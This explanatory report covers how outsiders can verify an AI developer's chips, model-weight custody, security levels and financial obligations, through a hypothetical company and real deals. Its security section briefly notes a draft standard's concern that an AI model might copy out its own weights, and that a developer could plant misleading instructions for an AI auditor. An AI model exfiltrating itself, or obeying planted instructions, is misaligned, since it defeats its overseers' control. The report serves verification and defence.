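A custody log records each time someone creates, moves, opens or deletes a copy, with the person's name, the reason and the approval. RAND recommends storing these records in a system that lets people add entries but not edit them. Each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. If the attester keeps the latest hash at the end of each quarter, Larkmoor cannot later rewrite that quarter's entries without the attester noticing.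 An entry can still be false when it is first written, and the log omits copies made through routes it does not cover.

Deletions are hard to verify for the same reason. The log may show that Larkmoor deleted 900 checkpoints in May, and the attester can see that they are no longer on the disk, but somebody could have copied one in April. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions research on proofs of memory erasure. Such a proof could show that a particular machine no longer held the weights, but could not rule out copies on other machines.

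Hashes and logs concern files, which customers never see, but a statistical signature identifies a model from its answers. Suppose Larkmoor's audited model answers "yes" to a certain question 60% of the time, and a retrained variant does so 50% of the time. After 20 tries, the attester would expect 12 yeses from one and 10 from the other, too small a difference to tell them apart. After 1,000 tries, the difference would be about 100, more than six times the typical random variation. By asking many such questions, an attester can check whether the public service is running the model that outside experts tested.

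A matching signature shows that two models behave alike on the questions asked, but they may still be different files. Larkmoor could also cheat by recognising the attester's questions and sending them to the audited model while everyone else got a different one. To make this harder, the attester should send its questions from ordinary accounts, mixed in with ordinary traffic. Signatures can also help detect stolen weights. If an unknown company starts selling a model that behaves just like Larkmoor's, that is grounds for an investigation, although the company may instead have trained its own model on Larkmoor's answers.

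An attester with access to the weights can also re-run a sample of logged questions to check whether the declared model gives the recorded answers. The rounding differences that complicate repeated training also occur here, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a Harvard researcher's prototype intended to overcome them.

### Tying a test result to one set of weights

Suppose an outside laboratory reports that Larkmoor's model refuses to help people build weapons. A reader may reasonably ask whether the laboratory tested the weights listed in the inventory or a more cautious version that Larkmoor had prepared for the test. Larkmoor would rather not hand over its weights to settle this, and the laboratory wants to keep its questions secret because Larkmoor could train the model to pass the test.

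Hardware attestation lets a checker verify which software was loaded into a protected part of a machine. Some processors can set aside an enclave, a region of memory that they encrypt so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. When the enclave starts, the chip signs a hash of the software inside. The checker sends a random number beforehand, and the chip has to include it in what it signs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that this stops a cheat from passing off an old report as new.

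*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of such an audit, built at the University of Cambridge. Once both sides have checked the enclave's signature, the developer encrypts its weights and the auditor encrypts its test questions and code so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave hashes everything it receives, runs the test, and publishes a signed statement containing the hashes and the score. Neither side sees the other's secrets, and anyone can check that the score came from those weights and that test.

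After the test, the design lets a customer send a question to an enclave that has loaded the same weights and receive a signed statement linking the question, the answer, the model and its score. If Larkmoor loaded different weights, the hash would not match and the enclave would stop.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time could use ordinary processors but not GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and compressed it to 4 bits per weight to fit the available memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising text and toxic answers. The costs below are per 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

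| | Compressed model in an enclave | Compressed model, no enclave | Full-precision model on a GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the paper's figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that matches the processors without an enclave. A test that required the model to generate a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

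The enclave's signature can prove that a compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The paper treats the compressed model's score as a valid approximation of the full model's, although the compressed Llama gave fewer correct answers than the original. There is also no guarantee that compression would leave a dangerous ability or a refusal unchanged. Customers should get the version that the auditor tested, or the auditor should test both.

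GPUs have since removed much of the slowdown from encryption. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on eight B200s with and without encryption. Well-configured systems lost 1–3% of their speed when answering questions and 10–13% in training, while untuned standard software lost 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting small slowdowns, but a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), gives similar figures from other work, with a slowdown of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection works, and they left out the time needed to start the enclave and check its signature.

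Model size still limits the use of enclaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that current GPU enclaves cannot span several GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid's results contradict this, at least for eight GPUs in one machine. Those eight GPUs have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory in total, enough for Larkmoor's 810-gigabyte model. The largest frontier models take up several terabytes and would need more than one machine, and *AViD Workshop 2026* calls enclaves generally impractical for them so far.

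Later designs refine what the chip signs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) has separate signed statements for the weights, the inputs, and the link between both and the answer. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), the audit record begins with a hash of the audited files, so the company cannot change them once the audit has started, though it could plant misleading instructions for an AI auditor beforehand. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that a signature identifies the software in an enclave but does not make it trustworthy, and that hidden code could copy out a user's data. Someone both sides trust therefore has to read the code.

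In the Cambridge prototype, Amazon was both the manufacturer that readers had to trust and the owner of the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which manufacturer's signature to trust. But this would put the weights in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one could leak them.

### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

An enclave protects one copy of the weights while it is in use. To check how a company protects all its copies, customers usually ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate.

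A SOC 2 report always covers the AICPA's security criteria, and the company may add others, such as confidentiality or privacy. The company describes its own system and chooses its own controls, and the accountant judges whether they meet the criteria. One of Larkmoor's controls, for example, might be that two people must approve every new copy of the weights.

A Type 1 report covers a single date. The accountant would conclude that the rule was in place and suitably designed on 31 December. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and the accountant also concludes whether the control worked throughout. The accountant might take 25 copies made between January and June, check each for two approvals, and list the tests and any exceptions in the report. Larkmoor could pass a Type 1 examination with a rule it introduced on 30 December, so anyone interested in custody of the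 weights should ask for a Type 2 report.

In a SOC 2 report, the description of the system matters as much as the auditor's opinion. Larkmoor could limit the description to the service that customers use and leave out the research cluster, where most of the stray copies are likely to be. It could also exclude the cloud company's controls, as many companies do, so readers would need a separate report from that company. SOC 2 reports are also restricted to customers and others who know enough to interpret them, and the public version, called SOC 3, omits the detailed tests.

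ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires a company to identify its risks, choose controls, record which ones apply and why, and keep checking and improving them. Certificates usually last three years, and the certification body returns each year for a smaller audit. The certificate shows that Larkmoor manages security in an organised way within a stated scope, but readers cannot learn from it which controls the auditors tested or how often those controls failed.

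Neither scheme has a special rule for model weights. An accountant could still test such a rule if Larkmoor adopted it as a control or published it as an extra criterion alongside SOC 2, but the difficulty is deciding what the rules should be.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study, the usual starting point, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

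| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Control and record access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights only on servers, encrypt them, and prevent or search for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use a few central locations, and require several people to approve each full copy |
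| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limit outgoing data in hardware, and use enclaves |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Disconnect stored weights from outside networks completely |

At SL3, even authorised staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, in an isolated room, or on a server that releases very little data. RAND suggests a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for such a server. Larkmoor's model takes up about 200 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per weight, so an insider would need 58 years to get it out at that rate.

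RAND also suggests a looser arrangement, in which up to 50 researchers each have a quota of one gigabyte a month. One dishonest researcher would still need 17 years to steal the weights. A hacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need four months, or one month if a quarter of the weights were enough to be dangerous, which RAND thinks possible for some designs. For Larkmoor's model, the 50 quotas together would total more than 70 times RAND's suggested overall limit of 1% of the weights a year. The attester should therefore test the total that can leave the system as well as each person's quota. A simple test is to try to send out more than the limit allows and see whether the system stops it. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

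It would be more accurate for an attester to report that Larkmoor had carried out 40 named measures than to certify that it "is at SL3". Readers could then judge which attackers those measures would stop. RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Some measures, such as 256-bit encryption, are precise enough to test, but others, such as promoting a security mindset, are not. A company could also adopt every measure for a level and still be unable to stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

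RAND revised the study in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgments, correct formatting and add to an appendix. The main later development is a draft standard for the highest security level, which RAND had said nobody could reach in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would put the company's research systems on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in even more restricted zones, each inside a single building. Anything above a small data limit could leave only on encrypted drives.

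This rule would let an attester count large authorised transfers almost as easily as chips, because each drive has a serial number and someone has to carry it past a guard. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short of the standard, because they depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory and check their code. The draft recognises that an AI model might try to copy its own weights out, but does not yet include measures specific to that threat. The group behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It wrote the draft as an addition to an existing American government catalogue of security controls, which should make it easier to audit than RAND's lists.

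RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the techniques behind a model. It lists 44 ways to steal them and sets out five levels of its own. Techniques are even harder to inventory than weights, because an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation.

The United States still has no official standard for an attester to use. IFP, a think tank, recommended in 2026 that government agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Attestation can supply only verification, but another RAND study, which looked at security rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, found that a working system also needs clear requirements, institutions capable of leading, and a way to enforce the rules.

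### What developers claim

Developers say little in public about how well they guard their weights. The speaker in *Security* could only estimate the companies' RAND levels, because none had published one. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. RAND's experts disagreed about this kind of measure. An attester could test Anthropic's claim in an afternoon, but no outside test appears to be public.

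*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, lists commitments to third-party audits among Anthropic's strengths. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has also committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's answers so that outsiders could trace them to a particular set of weights. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft. Their help shows that the companies take the subject seriously, but not that either company meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues also note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the draft.

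Outsiders have tested models far more than they have checked how developers protect the weights, and the same is true of OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose that every frontier audit cover model theft, alongside misuse and unintended behaviour. Until audits do, a customer who wants independent evidence will mostly have to rely on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, and should check whether these cover the places where the weights are kept.

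### A clean report and a stolen model

Suppose Larkmoor receives a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering January to June with no exceptions. In November, investigators discover that an intruder copied the weights of its best model in March. Whether the accountant made a mistake depends on how the intruder got them.

The intruder may have taken the weights from a partner company's backup that Larkmoor's description left out. In that case the opinion was correct about everything it covered, but its scope should have included every copy of Larkmoor's most sensitive asset.

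The controls may instead have worked exactly as described. Larkmoor had promised to install security updates within 21 days, and always did, but the intruder used a flaw for which no update existed. The accountant's opinion was again correct. It offered reasonable assurance that Larkmoor's controls met the criteria, but a skilled enough attacker can still get past controls that meet them.

The last possibility is that a control failed and the accountant missed it. Suppose the storage system recorded 400 new copies in the half-year, and the intruder made two of them through an engineer's account without a second approval. A random sample of 25 copies would have a 12% chance of including at least one of the two. If the accountant had drawn the sample from Larkmoor's approval forms, the chance would have been zero, because the intruder did not fill one in. The accountant should have started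 from the storage records, and with only 400 entries, a computer could have compared all of them with the approvals.

A SOC 2 description has to disclose serious incidents that the company has identified, but in June Larkmoor did not know about this one. The absence of a disclosed incident was therefore only weak evidence that no theft had occurred. RAND reports that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose a reader put the chance of such a theft in those six months at 5%. Six months without an alarm should lower that estimate to about 3.6% if Larkmoor's monitoring would detect 30% of thefts at the time, or to about 0.5% if it would detect 90%.

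The report would therefore be more useful if it described how well the monitoring worked. To test this, Larkmoor can keep a worthless file the same size as the weights under the same controls, and the attester can hire a skilled team to try to steal it. RAND recommends using elite outside attackers starting at SL3 and deliberately trying to smuggle out weights starting at SL4. If Larkmoor caught all ten attempts, its monitoring might still miss one attempt in four, because a system with that miss rate would catch all ten about 5% of the time. A state might also use methods that the hired team does not have.

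With results like these, an attester could support a conclusion along the following lines:

> In our opinion, Larkmoor's controls over copying the weights of the models listed in Appendix A met the published criteria and operated effectively from 1 January to 30 June. We searched the systems listed in Appendix B and found no copies missing from the inventory. Larkmoor detected nine of the ten attempts we commissioned to remove a test file. We express no conclusion on whether copies exist outside these systems.

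The last sentence does not establish that the model was safe from theft, because the evidence could not support a stronger claim. When the theft comes to light in November, ISAE 3000 requires the attester to respond if knowing about it in time might have changed the report. If the approval control had failed, the attester would probably have to withdraw or correct the opinion. If the intruder used an unknown flaw or a partner's backup, the opinion could stand, but Larkmoor's customers would still need to know that somebody else now has the model.

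## Liens, leases and purchase commitments

Other companies may have claims on Larkmoor's chips and weights, even if every chip on its list exists and nobody has copied the weights. A bank may have the right to seize some of the chips, a leasing company may own others, and Larkmoor may owe a supplier billions for machines that haven't arrived. An attester can't see any of this in the data centre, because owned, leased and pledged chips look the same.

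### Six kinds of claim

Suppose Larkmoor borrowed from a bank to buy its 60,000 running chips. It leases 20,000 chips for five years, which is most of their useful life, and another 10,000 for two years. It must also pay its cloud company for 10,000 reserved chips, whether or not it uses them.

| Claim | Who controls the asset now | Who controls it if Larkmoor defaults |
|---|---|---|
| **Lien:** the bank's claim on the 60,000 chips | Larkmoor | The bank, which may take and sell the chips |
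| **Finance lease:** 20,000 chips for five years | Larkmoor | The leasing company |
| **Operating lease:** 10,000 chips for two years | Larkmoor | The leasing company |
| **Take-or-pay commitment:** 10,000 reserved chips | The cloud company | The cloud company, which can also claim the unpaid minimum |
| **Guarantee:** a chip maker's promise to cover Larkmoor's rent | Larkmoor | The leasing company, though a guarantor that pays in full can usually take over its claims |
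| **Licence:** the cloud company's permission to run Larkmoor's model | Larkmoor owns the weights, and the cloud company runs a copy | Larkmoor or whoever buys the weights, usually subject to the licence |

American accounting rules class a lease as a finance lease if it comes close to a purchase, for example because it lasts for most of the equipment's life or because the rent adds up to nearly all of the equipment's value. Other leases are operating leases. Larkmoor has to put both kinds on its balance sheet, except leases of a year or less.

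Courts apply a different test. If Larkmoor cannot cancel a lease and can buy the chips for a dollar when it ends, a court will treat the deal as a loan secured on the chips, whatever the contract calls it. The leasing company could then lose the chips to Larkmoor's other creditors unless it has filed the public notice a bank would file for such a loan.

A guarantee that someone else gives for Larkmoor reduces its lenders' risk. If Larkmoor itself gives a guarantee for a subsidiary or a landlord, it takes on a debt that may never fall due and is therefore easy to leave off a list of what it owes.

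### How a creditor secures a claim

The American rules on liens are in Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted. The bank needs Larkmoor to sign a security agreement describing the collateral, meaning the assets the bank may take. Once the bank has lent the money and Larkmoor has rights in the chips, the bank can enforce the lien against Larkmoor.

To come ahead of other creditors, the bank usually also has to file a short public notice called a financing statement. It files the notice where Larkmoor is incorporated, so if Larkmoor is a Delaware company with chips in Ohio, the bank files in Delaware. If two lenders have liens on the same chips, the one that filed first generally gets paid first.

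After a default, the bank may collect the chips without going to court if it can do so peacefully. That is difficult if the chips are in a guarded building that belongs to someone else, so a careful lender gets the landlord's written agreement to let it in.

The same filing works for most intangible property. American law would probably treat weights as a trade secret, and a financing statement in Delaware would cover them. If Larkmoor has registered a copyright, the lender should record its claim at the US Copyright Office, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. Lenders often record claims on patents at the patent office as well as with the state.

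Enforcing a lien on weights is harder than obtaining one. A bank needs a complete, working copy, and it also needs other people to stop using theirs. It could ask an outside company to hold a copy from the start and release it if the developer defaults, but that would create another copy that somebody could steal.

### What a lien search shows

Anyone can search Delaware's records for financing statements under Larkmoor's name. Each one shows the debtor, creditor, collateral and filing date. A search is a cheap way to find a lender that Larkmoor has left off its list.

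The notice doesn't have to state the loan amount or show that a loan exists. A bank can file before it lends, and unless someone files a termination, the notice normally stays in force for five years, even if Larkmoor repays the loan in the first. The notice may also describe the collateral as "all assets". The security agreement has to be more specific, so the attester has to read it to learn whether a lien covers the weights.

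A search can also miss a lien that hasn't been filed yet. Suppose a supplier sells Larkmoor 20,000 chips on credit and delivers them on 1 December. The attester searches on 10 December and finds only the bank's year-old lien on all of Larkmoor's equipment. The supplier files notice of its own lien on 18 December. Because it financed the purchase and filed within 20 days of delivery, its claim on those chips comes ahead of the bank's. The attester should repeat the search in January.

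A lien search under "Larkmoor" also won't find liens on chips that belong to a subsidiary or a leasing company, so the attester has to search under each owner's name. Leasing companies don't have to file genuine leases, though many do in case a court decides the lease was really a loan. Claims under foreign law may not appear in any American record.

### What secured xAI's 2025 debt

In June 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, borrowed $5 billion through $3 billion in notes and $2 billion in term loans, all due in 2030. If the lenders had a lien on Grok's weights, the deal would be a useful precedent.

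xAI's creditors had some collateral. Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering*, a notice from a law firm that worked on the deal, calls the notes secured, and the firm's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility* describes a first-lien loan with a collateral agent. Neither notice identifies the collateral.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and had to describe xAI's debts to investors. The note on debt in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* (2026) names the companies that guaranteed the notes and loans, but not the collateral. The same note does describe the collateral for separate loans to X, the social network that xAI had acquired. Those lenders had a first-priority lien on substantially all of X's assets, which had a carrying amount of $42.1 billion.

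Exame's *X e startup xAI devem quitar dívida de US$ 17,5 bi* (2026) reports that xAI changed its debt terms in 2025 to protect the lenders' collateral by restricting asset transfers and further secured borrowing. These restrictions would help a lender with a claim on intellectual property, which a company can move to a subsidiary by signing a document, but they would also help a lender with a claim on chips. These documents do not establish whether the collateral included intellectual property or weights, but the security agreement would.

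SpaceX repaid the notes and both term loans in March 2026 with an unsecured $20 billion bridge loan. In June it sold $25 billion of unsecured bonds to repay the bridge loan, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Falls Overnight* (2026). The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s X, xAI plan to repay $17.5 billion in debt* reports that the $3 billion of xAI notes were set to be redeemed at about $1.17 on the dollar, or roughly $510 million more than their face value. A list of a developer's obligations should therefore include the cost of repaying early.

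SpaceX's list of repaid debts does not include a November 2025 sale-leaseback, in which an xAI subsidiary sold AI infrastructure and rented it back. SpaceX recorded about $4.5 billion of debt for the deal because it did not count as a true sale under accounting rules. Pau and Weinberg (2026), writing for The Information, identify the other party as Valor Equity Partners, whose chief executive is on SpaceX's board. A chip count would give the same total before and after such a deal, even though the company's rights to the chips had changed.

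SpaceX's filing also shows why an attester should read the conditions of a loan. When SpaceX acquired xAI, the extra debt in its new subsidiaries put it in technical default on its own bank credit line. SpaceX had borrowed nothing on that line, and the banks waived the default a month later. A developer in a weaker position might have lost access to the credit.

### Anthropic's $895.4 billion

Anthropic's amended share prospectus of 2 November 2026 disclosed commitments to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) notes that the total is nearly seven times the $132 billion Anthropic had in cash and short-term investments. But the payments run until 2045, so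 the $70 billion is a fairer comparison. It is a little over half of that $132 billion, and about a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

The table of contractual obligations had been blank through five confidential amendments and the first public filing, according to National Law Review (2026). Early drafts divided it into property leases, equipment leases and non-cancellable purchases. The public version uses operating leases, finance leases and purchase commitments. The completed table accounts for only about a third of the $895.4 billion:

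| Part of Anthropic's obligations | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purchase commitments in the table | $313.8 billion |
| Operating and finance leases in the table | About $6 billion |
| In the $895.4 billion total but outside the table | About $575 billion |
| Estimated payments outside the total | $150–175 billion |

The $6 billion and $575 billion come from subtraction. Much of the $575 billion is probably leases that Anthropic has signed but that have not started. Accounting rules keep a lease off the balance sheet until the equipment is available for use. SpaceX likewise left $1.6 billion of leases off its balance sheet at the end of 2025. Anthropic's equipment leases connected with Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, total about $161 billion, far more than the leases in the table.

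The total excludes the $150–175 billion because those contracts do not fix a dollar amount. Most of it is the $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on more Google chips, and over $20 billion is for AMD chips. Including it would bring the total to $1.05–1.07 trillion. Anthropic's wording is defensible, but it would be wrong to read $895.4 billion as the most it could spend under existing arrangements.

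Anthropic could also pay less than the total. The Hindustan Times lists up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity from SpaceX among the commitments. The newsletter capefearadvisors found one of these agreements in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Three years of payments would come to about $45 billion, but Anthropic could end the agreement after paying about $3.75 billion. If SpaceX ended it, Anthropic would lose the chips.

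For each contract, an attester should ask for the maximum payment, the minimum the developer would still owe if it gave notice today, and the amount due within a year. These figures would let a lender see how much of the total the developer could avoid paying.

None of these news and legal reports establishes which figures Anthropic's auditor covered. In an American prospectus, the auditor's opinion normally covers the annual accounts but not those for later quarters, such as SpaceX's for March 2026. The table of obligations usually appears in management's discussion, on which the auditor gives no opinion. If Anthropic's prospectus followed this pattern, the auditor would have covered the purchase commitments disclosed in the accounts for the end of 2025, which the Hindustan Times puts at $55 billion. The $895.4 billion and the estimate outside it would be the company's own figures. A lender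 should check the audit report before relying on either.

### Why the press totals differed

Before the November amendment, readers could find totals of $518 billion and $807 billion, only a month apart. The lower figure came from Reuters on 29 September. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carries the Reuters report, which drew on an early confidential prospectus and gave amounts for six partners:

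| Partner | Amount (billions) | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 | Largely non-cancellable leases |
| Google | $111.1 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| xAI | $84.5 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 | Non-cancellable unless Microsoft breaches the contract |
| AMD | $20.0 | Expected to exceed this amount |

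The amounts add up to $518.2 billion. Without xAI and AMD, they come to $413.7 billion, or about 80% of the total, which matches the share Reuters reported as binding.

The higher figure was MarketWatch's estimate of potential spending under the public filing of 26 October. IBTimes UK warns that the estimate combined commitments with possible spending on different terms. By the time of that filing, the maximum for xAI's capacity had risen by $36 billion and Google's commitment by about $3 billion. The other Google chips could add as much as $150 billion. An October draft also included $86 billion for Nvidia chips from smaller cloud companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. These four amounts total $275 billion, close to the $289 billion difference, although MarketWatch may have calculated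 its total differently.

Other journalists got different numbers from the same October filing. Tom's Hardware calculated roughly $800 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), relaying Fortune, gives $542–567 billion, made up of $417 billion in agreements and $125–150 billion in reserved capacity. It also lists $125.2 billion in five-year lease payments, excluding interest. If those are the Broadcom leases, interest may explain why others put them at $161 billion, and adding both figures would count the same chips twice.

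### Companies set up to own the chips

Some of the chips Anthropic uses belong to special-purpose vehicles, which are companies that exist mainly to own them. Such a company borrows money from investors to buy chips, leases the chips to Anthropic, and repays the investors from the rent.

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, published by an investor in Anthropic, described a deal of this kind in June 2026, before public confirmation that it had closed. The vehicle would borrow about $36 billion to buy TPUs for data centres reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The reported plan had two groups of senior notes, worth $6 billion and $25 billion, and $4.5 billion of junior notes. Broadcom would support the value of the chips behind the senior notes. According to capefearadvisors, Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the vehicle's roughly $35 billion of debt.

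A larger deal followed on 26 October. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), also relaying Fortune, reports that Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone would finance a new company to buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment, with deliveries from 2027. If Anthropic fails to pay the rent on the equipment and it sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will make up the difference.

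Suppose Anthropic defaulted with $50 billion outstanding, and the equipment sold for $20 billion. Broadcom's guarantee would cover 72.5% of the outstanding amount, or $36.25 billion, so Broadcom would pay the $16.25 billion not met by the sale. The lenders would have to seek the remaining $13.75 billion from Anthropic or other sources. Broadcom's maximum liability could reach about $43 billion once the equipment is running. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, said such guarantees may reduce the risk for individual lenders while concentrating it in the financial system.

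Augment reports that the parties to the earlier deal meant to keep it off the balance sheet. The vehicle's debt may well stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, but Anthropic would normally have to record its obligation to pay rent once the leases begin. Because the vehicle's debt, Anthropic's rent and Broadcom's guarantee all depend on the same chips, adding them together to estimate the industry's debts would overstate the total.

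A lease obligation can also become debt. Under an agreement from March 2026, Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. Each payment made this way would reduce the rent Anthropic owes and increase its borrowing by the same amount, so an attester has to examine its lists of leases and debts on the same date. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions.

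### Finding obligations that are not on the list

Larkmoor can leave out a debt as easily as a building, so the attester looks for both by starting from records that Larkmoor did not prepare. Bank statements for the weeks after the reporting date are a good first source. Suppose Larkmoor gives the attester its list of obligations on 31 December, and on 15 January it pays $40 million to a leasing company that isn't on the list. The attester asks for the contract and finds that Larkmoor must pay the same amount every month for another three years, so the list omitted an obligation of about $1.4 billion.

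Some obligations involve no payment for years, so the attester also reads board minutes, where directors approve large contracts and guarantees. Insurance policies on the chips can reveal a lender, because lenders often require the insurer to pay them if a fire destroys their collateral. The attester should write to banks and suppliers and ask for a list of all their dealings with Larkmoor, because if they are asked only to confirm a particular balance, they may not mention a second contract. The attester should also write to companies that Larkmoor says it owes nothing.

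The attester should ask each counterparty whether it has any side agreements with Larkmoor. A contract may let Larkmoor cancel with 90 days' notice while a separate letter requires it to pay for two years. Deals with directors or their firms need particular attention, because Larkmoor's staff may be reluctant to question them.

Counterparties' public filings can help reveal debts, as they can hidden sites. Besides the SpaceX agreement, capefearadvisors traced a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky to a July filing by TeraWulf, a data-centre company. But it found a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, only in a CoreWeave press release, not in the company's filings with the US securities regulator. A contract's absence from the filings is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist.

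Even after these steps, the list could be incomplete, because a secret guarantee that has never required a payment might be recorded only in the signed document. The attester should ask Larkmoor's managers to state in writing that they have disclosed all guarantees, but as with a chip count, their statement is only one piece of evidence.

### What happens to weights in a bankruptcy

Suppose Larkmoor can't pay its debts and files under Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. The filing immediately stops most creditors from seizing its property. Larkmoor's managers usually stay in charge under court supervision, though the court can replace them with a trustee.

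Larkmoor may keep a chip lease if it makes up the missed payments and can show that it will make future ones. It may instead reject the lease, in which case the leasing company gets the chips back and has a claim for damages that may recover only a few cents on the dollar. Returned servers are a security risk because their storage drives may contain checkpoints. Unlike an accelerator's memory, the drives keep their contents when the power goes off. A leasing company that owns the drives could copy the weights on them, even though it does not own the weights.

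The court can allow Larkmoor to sell the weights free of liens under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. If the bank has a lien on the weights securing an $8 billion debt and a buyer offers $5 billion, the sale normally needs the bank's consent, although the law allows a few exceptions. The buyer then takes the weights without the lien, and the bank has a claim on the $5 billion instead. The bank can also bid for the weights itself, using the debt in place of cash.

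A sale "free of liens" does not remove the copies of a model that other companies hold. Suppose Larkmoor had licensed its model to a cloud company, which runs the weights on its own machines. If Larkmoor rejects the licence, section 365(n) lets the cloud company keep using the intellectual property for the rest of the term, as long as it keeps paying royalties. Larkmoor no longer has to supply updates, so the cloud company could end up running a model whose safety flaws nobody is fixing. Customers who only send questions to Larkmoor's servers are worse off, since they probably have a service contract and no copy of the model.

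If Larkmoor sells the weights instead of rejecting the licence, the cloud company may lose its rights, because courts have disagreed about whether such rights survive a sale. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that a sale could end a tenant's similar rights when the tenant had not objected. A bankruptcy court in New Jersey held in 2014 that licensees keep their rights unless they agree to give them up. The cloud company should therefore object before the sale, and a bidder should ask who has a copy and on what terms. An attested list of copies and licences would be more useful to both than one that Larkmoor's managers compiled after the company ran out of money.

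Whoever runs Larkmoor during the case must preserve its assets for the creditors, which is a reason to keep the weights secure, since they may lose much of their value if they leak. But this duty may do little to protect the public, because an old model might have no commercial value and still be dangerous if it leaked. Bankruptcy law provides for an independent ombudsman when a company wants to sell customers' personal data against its own privacy policy, but it has no equivalent for weights.

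Managers and trustees must still obey state law while they run the company, and export controls or a national-security review may block a foreign buyer. In a 1986 case about contaminated oil, the Supreme Court held that a trustee could not abandon property in violation of state laws that protect public health or safety from identified hazards. A state might argue that the same rule covers abandoned drives that hold a dangerous model, but courts would first need to find a state law that abandoning the drives would violate.

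Even a clear legal duty would be of little use if Larkmoor could not pay its security staff. Its cash may be part of the bank's collateral, in which case it would need the bank's consent or a court order to spend it. Larkmoor could prepare by putting six months of security costs ($24 million, at $4 million a month) into a separate account that an outsider controls. An attester could confirm the balance with the bank holding the account, and should have a bankruptcy lawyer check whether Larkmoor's other creditors could claim the money.

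## What the chips and weights are worth

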